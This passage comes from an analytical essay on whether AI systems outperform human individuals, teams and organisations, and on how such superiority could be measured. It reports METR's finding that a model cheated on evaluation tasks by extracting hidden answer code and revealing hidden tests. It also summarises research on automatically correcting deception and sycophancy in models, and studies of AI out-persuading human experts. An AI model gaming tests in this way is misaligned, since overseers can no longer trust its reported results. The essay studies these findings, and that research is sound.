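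Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection is sound. Taking the median of many people's forecasts lets their errors cancel, but it misses the benefit of one forecaster telling the others that they have misread the question, or that an important report came out yesterday. The Good Judgment Project's results suggest that discussion does help in forecasting, though probably less than in code-breaking, because nobody can verify a forecast until the event has happened.

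Good Judgment also asks how much of the AI systems' skill is their own. In earlier work on ForecastBench, forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. A market price combines the bets of many people, so a system that copies it will forecast about as well as a large human group, but no better. Good Judgment doesn't show that the leading 2026 systems copy market prices, but anyone testing whether AI forecasts better than people should check for it.

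As further evidence, *Not So Fast* mentions that the Metaculus Pros had led in every contest by a large margin, but this was no longer true by the time Metaculus published its spring results in September.

The AI systems are already much faster and cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, whereas the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. That is about a thousandth of the time, which easily meets the speed condition in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. But the contests with the Pros show at most that AI forecasts are about as good as the experts', not reliably better.

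Parity on these questions may not extend to others. The Cup covers about four months, so it does not test forecasts over several years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary questions from conditional ones, such as how many flats developers would build if a city capped rents. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters.

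### Automated researchers against 28 people

Research is a harder test than forecasting, because a researcher has to find the method as well as the answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct faults in other AI models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents used the company's model Claude Opus 4.8.

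Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the faulty model and wrote the program for it. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator for a score. The agents could see and build on each other's results, so they too were a team.

The score measures how much of the fault a method removes. If a model gives honest answers to 60% of the test questions and a method raises this to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five such tests with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

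The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had written a paper about at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues then carried out each idea and scored it on the same tests.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults. On average, they overtook it after 6.4 hours of experiments, or about 32 hours of work across all five agents.

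This result is less favourable to AI than it sounds, because only the agents could learn from their mistakes. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and do not treat the study as a direct comparison of agents and people.

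The agents also made more attempts, trying roughly 150 methods for each fault, while people proposed about four. If the quality of both groups' ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 independent ideas would be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. The agents' methods were not independent, since later ones built on earlier ones, but the calculation shows that agents could win this contest without having better ideas on average than researchers.

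Being able to try 150 methods is still an advantage in practice. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150. A laboratory that only wants the best method may not care whether it came from insight or persistence. A fair test of whether the agents are better than a team would have to give the 28 researchers computers, let them share results and allow them the same 48 hours.

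Chen and colleagues also tested whether human guidance helped the agents. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the researchers' ideas and could abandon it later. They did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This resembles the human obsolescence test, which measures whether people can still improve a machine's work. But the people contributed only one idea at the start, and the agents in both groups had read the same human research, so the experiment tests a small part of what people could add.

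The study also compared an AI agent's work with that of a large organisation, Anthropic. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best version scored 65% on an automated test of the model's behaviour. The fully trained version that Anthropic released scored 72%.

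With only about 2,400 training examples, the agent came close to Anthropic's result but did not match it, even though it had an easier job. It optimised the model for the same kind of test that produced the final score, which probably raised its result, while Anthropic's training had to prepare the model for a much wider range of situations.

### Persuasion against individual experts

In these studies, AI's largest lead over human experts is in persuasion, but those experts worked alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the statement again.

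AI was more persuasive than every kind of human persuader:

| Human persuaders | How many | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, received about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues coached them by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

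The last experiment measured what people did as well as what they believed. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

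One proposed explanation for the AI's persuasiveness is that it makes more factual claims. It made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when limited, and across groups, the number of claims was closely related to the persuasive effect. But this is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6, or 54%, to only about five per conversation. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive.

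Hackenburg and colleagues did not test human teams, and it is hard to predict how one would do because speed matters. To match the AI's 294 words in the time a debater needs for one message, five or six people would have to write at once and combine their text into one coherent reply. A team with a researcher, a writer and an editor might come closer than any individual did, but its replies might also be repetitive or arrive too late.

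The size of the lead also depends on when researchers measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

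All of these conversations were in writing, between strangers. Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can respond to someone's expression and the AI's typing speed would matter much less. The experiment therefore does not show that AI would raise more money door to door.

### Individuals, teams and organisations

The results look quite different when we sort them by the size of the human group. The table includes OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional work and Epoch AI's mathematics competition. An empty cell means none of these studies made the comparison.

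| Task | Against individuals | Against small teams | Against large organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (ICPC) | | AI ahead, with 12 problems solved to the best team's 11 | |
| Mathematics competition | | AI slightly ahead of the average team, but behind the eight teams combined | |
| Forecasting | AI first in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup | About level with the pooled forecasts of ten professionals | |
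| Correcting faults in AI models | AI ahead of researchers who could not test or revise their ideas | | AI behind Anthropic's own training, 65% to 72% |
| Political persuasion in writing | AI ahead of elite debaters by 4.6 points | | |
| Fundraising in writing | AI ahead of professional canvassers, by about 21 pence to 7 | | |
| Self-contained professional tasks (GDPval) | AI probably ahead | | |

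## How could superiority be tested when no human baseline exists?

Researchers have rarely compared AI with large organisations, partly because nobody knows what a large group of experts would score on the same tasks. They can sometimes test for superiority without that baseline by giving a machine problems that nobody has solved, checking forecasts against later events, or having machines and people compete directly. These methods suit mathematics, forecasting and games, but are much less useful for work that people have to judge, such as a housing policy or a novel.

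### Why tests fail near the top

A test can compare two systems only if both get some answers right and some wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. Suppose the key for a translation test is wrong on 4 of 100 questions. A perfect system would score 96%, while a system that repeats the key's mistakes would score 100%.

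Harder questions help, but they are expensive. According to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about a hundred thousand dollars. Human baselines add to the cost, especially for large groups. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparing the machine with tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years. If 20,000 people did this full time at $150 an hour, the rate for researchers in the study of automated AI safety research, the baseline for a single problem would cost about $60 billion.

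Even small baselines are often poor. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and argued that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons. They propose a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline.

Evaluation is hardest when nobody can do the work as well as the machine. A bilingual judge who makes mistakes in 5 of 100 letters will struggle to distinguish a system that makes one mistake from a system that makes three. Even the best physicists might not know whether a machine's new theory of physics was better than theirs or only more convincing. Genewein and colleagues expect the measurement of AI progress to become a substantial research field that needs a lot of resources.

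Human judgement still works where people are ahead. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff could recognise a useless test because they design tests themselves. If a model became much better at designing tests than they are, they would find its designs harder to grade.

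### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR times people on a set of software tasks, or estimates how long they would need. It then runs each model on every task, around eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

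1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

where *H* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half. For an invented model with a four-hour horizon and *b* = 1, the curve gives these results:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 27 minutes | 90% |
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |

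A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person four hours. Someone who needs it to succeed 99% of the time can rely on it only for tasks that take a couple of minutes.

Human baselines are weakest for the longest tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in its original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only 5 of these and estimated the other 26. The horizons of the strongest models therefore depend heavily on estimates of how long people would take.

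The people METR timed were not necessarily the best. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls them a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* says that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. A task that METR lists as ten hours could therefore take such an expert as little as one hour.

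Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR introduced the larger set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

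To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model cannot do. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours but could not set a firm upper limit, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

In June, METR (2026) ran into another difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

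| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The standard method makes the most sense for someone who wants to know how often the model did the assigned job. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

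Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because the same multiple of human time can represent different amounts of improvement, it is not a consistent measure for definitions of superintelligence that require a machine to be "much better" than people.

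### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's tasks are well defined and have solutions that a computer can score, so success on them does not guarantee similar success in a workplace. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved starting it.

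Naam estimates from company data that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR horizons he compares these with are 33 and 41 times as long, but they are projected rather than measured. The gap is also partly due to METR's slower human times, and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's data because some requests were ambiguous or impossible. Still, a gap this large is good reason not to treat a horizon on METR's tasks as a forecast of how a system will do at real research.

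Even a perfect measurement would compare the model with only one person. As Witkin notes, none of METR's original tasks involves working or competing with other agents. METR also scores each attempt as a success or a failure, so a model's score doesn't improve if it does a task better than the person did. If the trend continued until models had a one-year horizon, they would complete half of the projects that take one skilled person a year. Twenty people working for a year might still outperform them, because they could take on a much larger project and check one another's work.

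### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved problem provides a kind of human baseline, because everyone who has tried it has failed. Epoch AI applies this idea in FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of open mathematics problems announced in September 2026. It is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died. Mathematicians can often check a solution they could not have found, so the judges don't have to be as good at solving the problems as the machine.

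However, a list of open problems leaves out every problem people have already solved. Suppose people have solved 900 of 1,000 problems, and a machine without access to their solutions could solve 500 of those 900 plus 5 of the remaining 100. The machine leads 5 to 0 on the open problems, but people lead 900 to 505 on the full set. Solving an open problem shows that a machine can do something people have not done, but not that it is better at mathematics overall.

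The amount of human effort also varies between problems. Hundreds of mathematicians may have worked on one for decades, while a single student may have spent an afternoon on another. A fairer test would fix a list of problems in advance, give people and machines the same year to work on it, and count how many each side solved.

A computer can check some proofs without relying on human judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web. The same model produced OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Genewein and colleagues describe this result as a proof of "finite-time blowup" for the forced version of the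 problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Blowup means that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly stops doing so after a finite time.

They also list candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. A refutation is only a candidate until someone has checked it. Even a correct Lean proof can mislead if the formal statement differs from the original question. For example, if the statement accidentally includes conditions that nothing can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about the things that satisfy them. A mathematician therefore still has to read the statement, though that is usually much easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

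A large number of correct proofs from a model would be strong evidence of its skill in mathematics. To compare it with people, researchers would also need to know how many problems it tried and failed to solve, how much computing it used, and what a group of mathematicians could have done with the same resources. Researchers would still learn little about fields where answers are harder to verify.

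### Forecasts and direct contests

Forecasts have a similar advantage, because they can be checked against what happens, and the judges need no special expertise. A forecaster can beat any human group by being more accurate, but chance limits how far ahead even a perfect forecaster can get.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70%, and a good human team says 60%. If forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the outcome, the perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and the team a slightly worse 0.22. Examiners would need about 340 independent questions like this for the lead to reach the margin of 2 that Chojecki suggests for superintelligence. The Metaculus Cup has about fifty. A machine with perfect judgement could therefore look only slightly better than a good team. For questions about the distant future, examiners must also wait years for the answers.

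In a direct contest, such as chess or a negotiation, neither side can reach a maximum score as long as someone can still beat it. Contests also let researchers compare people with machines that are too strong for them, without the two having to play each other. Suppose one machine beats the best human team in 10 of every 11 games, and a newer machine beats the first one just as often. Under the standard rating formula, the odds multiply, so the newer machine should beat the human team in about 100 of 101 games.

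This calculation assumes that strength is a single quantity, as Chalmers's ladder of intelligence does. But the newer machine may be unusually good at exploiting the older one's weaknesses, in which case people might do better against it than the ratings suggest. Occasional games against people would reveal this. The larger limitation is that most valuable work has no opponent and no rule for deciding who won.

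### Combined indices

When models reach the top of one benchmark, researchers can continue the comparison on a harder one. Ho and colleagues developed a statistical method for joining benchmarks together, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best explain all the scores. An invented example shows why this works:

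| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 0% |
| Middle | 90% | 20% |
| New | 100% | 70% |

The easy benchmark separates the old model from the middle one, and the hard benchmark separates the middle one from the new one. Because both benchmarks measure the middle model, researchers can place all three models on a single scale even though neither benchmark measures all three well.

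Such an index can track AI progress over many years, but it mainly compares models with each other. To add a human group, researchers would have to test it on enough of the same benchmarks, which brings back the problem of cost. The index also inherits any bias in the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speed-up in its measures may not extend to tasks that are hard to verify. METR studied Anthropic's internal index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

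A more basic objection, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that AI has no measure like temperature, where one extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A small rise in a benchmark score could reflect a huge improvement in ability, or hardly any. Lewis accepts that the scores usually put models in roughly the right order. That would be enough to support a claim that one system is better than another, but not that it "far surpasses" the other. For that, researchers need units with a meaning outside the test, such as errors per hundred letters, days saved or lives saved.

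### Is superiority undecidable?

Some writers have argued that mathematics limits what we can know about intelligent machines. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general method could guarantee control over them, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. A related result, Rice's theorem, concerns the function that a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some of these functions have a property and others don't, no program can decide for all programs whether their functions have it. If superiority is such a property, it seems that nobody could test for it.

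Fox disputes part of this argument. He writes that Rice's theorem applies to what a program computes, but many traits of a machine also depend on how it computes. Running time is one example, because two programs can give identical answers at very different speeds. Some of these traits vary between machines but are still easy to decide. For example, anyone can check whether a simple machine has exactly ten internal states by counting them.

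Any practical definition of superiority includes a time limit, which makes a test possible. Examiners can run the machine on each task until the deadline and score whatever it has produced, and they will always finish if the list of tasks is finite. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible program, so someone might still be able to prove a claim about one particular machine.

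The theorem would matter if we demanded certainty that a machine would outperform people on every task it could face. Fox calls that a tremendously high bar, because it requires a mathematical proof based on a description of the machine. We judge surgeons and engineers by their results in a sample of cases, without requiring such a proof. We can judge machines the same way, and the difficulty is choosing a good sample and a fair comparison.

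### Designing a fair test

Suppose a city wants to know whether a machine designs better heating systems than the best groups of engineers. It installs both sides' designs in similar blocks of flats and measures how much each one cuts the residents' energy bills, so nobody has to judge which design looks more ingenious. To prevent either side from reusing a stored solution, the city chooses the buildings only after both have finished preparing. It announces the required margin in advance. For example, the machine might have to cut bills by at least 5 percentage points more than the engineers in 90% of the contests.

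The two sides should have equal budgets, but that could mean equal time or equal money. At the hourly rates in the study of automated safety research, $4 for an AI agent and $150 for a researcher, $1.2 million buys 300,000 hours of work by agents or 8,000 hours by humans. With equal money, a machine may win because it costs less per hour, so the city should also publish the results for equal time. It should also choose the harness before the test, since changing the harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

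Both sides need to know before the test what counts as cheating, because deciding afterwards could completely change the outcome, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. A design that cuts the recorded bill by interfering with the meter should count as a failure, and the city should report how often this happened.

People still have to judge some qualities, such as whether residents will find the controls easy to understand. The city can test these judges by planting mistakes in some of the designs. If the judges miss 60% of the planted mistakes, they will probably miss a similar share of the real ones, and perhaps more if the machine's mistakes are subtler. When judges miss most of the planted mistakes, their preference for one side's designs is weak evidence that those designs are better.

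The city could not afford to hire 20,000 engineers, but it could test groups of several sizes and see how much the larger ones gain. Suppose the machine cuts bills by 35%. Here are two possible sets of results for the engineers:

| Engineers in the group | Savings, first case | Savings, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 25 | 24% | 25% |
| 125 | 25% | 30% |

In the first case, adding people has almost stopped helping, so the machine would probably beat a much larger group too. In the second, every fivefold increase in group size adds 5 percentage points. If that continued, a group of 625 would equal the machine and a group of 3,125 would beat it. The machine beats every group in the table in both cases, but only in the first does the city have good reason to think it would beat any group, whatever its size.

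## Would superiority require better integration of abilities?

A machine that beats the best groups of people will have to combine many abilities in a single long project, which the systems of 2026 still do unreliably. It is less certain that combining them, or integration, would take a separate breakthrough. Larger models might integrate their skills without one, and many copies of a human-level system might be enough for work that can be split into separate parts.

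### Three meanings of "require"

A machine must be able to fly to count as an aircraft. Engineers needed a light engine to build the first powered aircraft, although an engine is not part of the definition. Airlines must inspect aircraft regularly to use them safely, although an uninspected aircraft can still fly.

The claim that superintelligence requires long-term memory is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that a system without such memory would not meet the definition, that nobody could build a superintelligence without it, or that people could not use or verify one without it. We can check the first claim by reading the definition. The second is much harder to establish, because a single superintelligence without long-term memory would refute it.

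The definitions of superintelligence require a machine to integrate its abilities successfully, but not to have any particular kind of memory or internal structure, because they are based on results. They cover nearly all tasks, including projects that occupy a large group for years. A machine that could do every step of such a project but could not connect the steps would fail.

### Abilities that current systems lack

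Today's models learn during training, and developers then freeze the parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Suppose one of these models manages the heating in 500 blocks of flats and, in the first block, detects that a certain make of valve tends to stick. Continual learning, which means improving through experience without losing old skills, would make it better at diagnosing faults by the time it reached the last block. Long-term memory would let it recall which flats have the valve.

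The system also needs to plan, for instance to reschedule repairs when a boiler arrives late. A world model, an internal model of how things respond to actions, would help it predict which flats will lose heat if it closes a pipe. These abilities depend on each other, since a plan will probably fail if the system forgets relevant facts or makes wrong predictions.

Genewein and colleagues write that current models still have clear limitations in continual learning, robust planning and tasks with very long texts. They say there is fairly broad agreement that the standard recipe of training on huge datasets and then fine-tuning is not enough for human-level AI. But they think researchers may be able to add the missing abilities without replacing the current approach.

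Developers already compensate with software around the model. One such harness preserved GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning and greatly raised its score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But success at these small games does not show that Astra could learn on the job for months.

Some agents gain little from longer sessions. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to improve their solution to a machine-learning problem. Their average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. The agents used a fairly small model, so stronger systems may do better.

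*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems with the simple alternative of starting again many times and keeping the best attempt. With ten times as many independent attempts, the new best result beats the old one in 10 of 11 cases, a gain of 400 Elo points. The agents' gains eventually slowed until further work on the same attempt had no advantage over fresh attempts. An engineer a month into a project would hope to do better than someone starting over, by using what they had learned.

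### The weakest-link argument

If a project requires *n* independent steps to succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the project succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With ten steps that are each 95% reliable, it succeeds only about 60% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

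A single weak ability can hold back a whole project. If nine steps have 99% reliability and the tenth has 50%, the project succeeds 46% of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise this only to 50%, but improving the weak step to 90% would raise it to 82%. A jagged profile of abilities therefore matters more for long projects than for separate tasks.

A system with perfect individual abilities can still fail if it passes information between them unreliably. Suppose it performs all ten steps of a project flawlessly but has a 5% chance of passing on a wrong measurement at each of the nine handovers. It would complete only 63% of its projects.

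In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) apply a similar argument to language models, which write one small piece of text at a time. They cite a formula from their co-author Yann LeCun, in which the chance of a correct answer is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the chance of an error in each piece and *n* is the number of pieces. They conclude that long tasks make such models brittle.

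The formula assumes that the system never corrects a mistake. If a system with 95% reliability detects four out of five failures and gets one more attempt at each, its reliability per step rises to 98.8%, and it completes about 89% of ten-step projects. OpenAI's research agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. If doubling a task's length doubled the number of equally risky steps, the formula would give a completion rate of about 21% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, but the estimate was 35%. The longer tasks may have been easier in other ways, but the agents probably also recover from some of their errors.

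The same arithmetic applies to people. A team of ten specialists who each do their part correctly 95% of the time will also fail about 40% of the time unless they check one another's work. The argument therefore shows that a superior machine needs reliable steps and good error correction, but not that one mind must have all the abilities. Several systems could share the work if they coordinated well enough.

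### Copying and sharing experience

Human groups lose part of their potential through poor coordination, and AI systems have advantages that might reduce this loss. Genewein and colleagues list six that grow with computing power: AI systems can take in and produce information faster, think faster, hold more in working memory, move between computers, make exact copies of themselves and share what they have experienced.

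Copying an AI system also copies its memory. If one system has spent a year learning to repair old boilers, its owner could run 500 copies with the same experience the next morning, whereas training 500 engineers would take years. Identical systems can also combine the changes that training makes to their parameters, so each learns from what all of them have done.

Records of experience can omit the reasons for an action, though. A record may show that an expert closed a valve but not the noise that made her do it, so a system that learns from the record may close valves at the wrong time.

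Fast communication could also change how organisations work. Human managers can talk to only a few people at once, which is one reason large companies have layers of management. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee at once. But experiments with current agents show that exchanging messages quickly does not guarantee good coordination.

### When several agents beat one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group, giving both the same total number of working steps. In some groups, a manager directed the other agents. In other groups, the agents talked directly to each other or worked separately until one of them combined the results.

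| Task | Best group compared with one agent | Worst group compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% better | 57% better |
| Finding information on the web | 9% better | 35% worse |
| Common office tasks | 6% better | 11% worse |
| Running commands on a computer | 2% better | 19% worse |
| Fixing software | 2% worse | 15% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% worse | 70% worse |

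Financial analysis suits groups of agents because they can study regulations, company filings and news at the same time, but the steps in the Minecraft tasks depend on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A group split the work among three agents, with one handling the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the third could have done everything.

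Groups of agents also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The exact threshold is uncertain, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and the software and computer-command tests used just 20 tasks each. All the AI models date from 2025 or earlier.

A simple model in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows why strong agents have less to gain from discussion. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the wrong answers but also leads agents to abandon 10% of the right ones. A group that starts with 60% of its answers right improves to 66%, while a group that starts with 90% falls to 84%. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%. These rates are invented, and the model assumes they stay the same however many agents are right.

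Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also points out that many experiments compare a group with one attempt by one agent, so the group may win only because it makes more attempts. Choi and colleagues reported that a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, but a majority vote among five answers without debate was right 74.7% of the time.

If all the agents start with the same information, discussion may help them think, but it cannot add information about the answer. Discussion can be essential when each agent knows something different. Suppose three agents each hold a card with a 0 or a 1 and must decide whether the total is odd. Knowing any two cards still leaves a 50% chance that the total is odd, but knowing all three gives the answer.

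Agents often use this advantage badly. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model half the information each and compared them with one copy that had all of it. They tested 11 models on 32 tasks that a single agent could solve easily. The weakest models succeeded about half as often when they had to work in pairs. The agents made up facts, failed to ask for what they needed, did not combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it.

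Stronger models lost less, and instructions that addressed these four mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss. This suggests that coordination may improve as models do. The comparison also put the pairs at a disadvantage, because a single agent could handle all the information in these tasks, which may not be possible in a very large project.

### The best size for a team

Wang and colleagues used many agents more successfully by dividing 100 of them into ten teams of ten, letting the members of each team share notes, and keeping the best team's result. On 10 of 12 tasks, this beat the best of 100 agents that worked alone. On the four tasks where they also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%.

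A short calculation can explain most of the advantage over separate agents on the machine-learning problem above. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is about 1.5 above.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working alone | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 82 |
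| Teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 92 |

The teams had fewer attempts, but each attempt was so much better that their best result was higher. One team of 100 had only one attempt and did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks.

This method works only when a computer can score every attempt, much as human groups do best when they can recognise the right answer. Adding a manager also made the teams worse, although in financial analysis teams with a manager did slightly better than the rest. This is probably because a manager helps when a task has separate parts, but restricts the search when every agent is trying to solve the same problem.

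Other experiments find that groups can become too large, but the best size varies. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning rose with up to four debating agents and then fell. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the least text per agent in groups of about eight, though using less text doesn't mean they succeeded more often. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used older models, found that performance beyond the best size fell sharply on reasoning tasks and less sharply on knowledge tasks.

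Sometimes developers can avoid the problem of coordinating several agents by giving one agent a library of skills. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), this can come close to a group's performance with much less computation. But as the library grows, the agent starts choosing the wrong skill, especially when several are similar, so developers then face a coordination problem within the single agent.

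### Four pathways to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could progress from human level to superintelligence. They depend on integration to different degrees:

| Pathway | How it would work | Role of integration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, data and larger models | Small if larger models learn to combine their abilities; large if the computing power runs many copies that must cooperate |
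| New paradigms | Researchers discover different designs or training methods | Depends on the discovery, which might itself supply a missing ability |
| Agent collectives | Many human-level systems form organisations or markets | Essential, because the group's advantage comes from working together |
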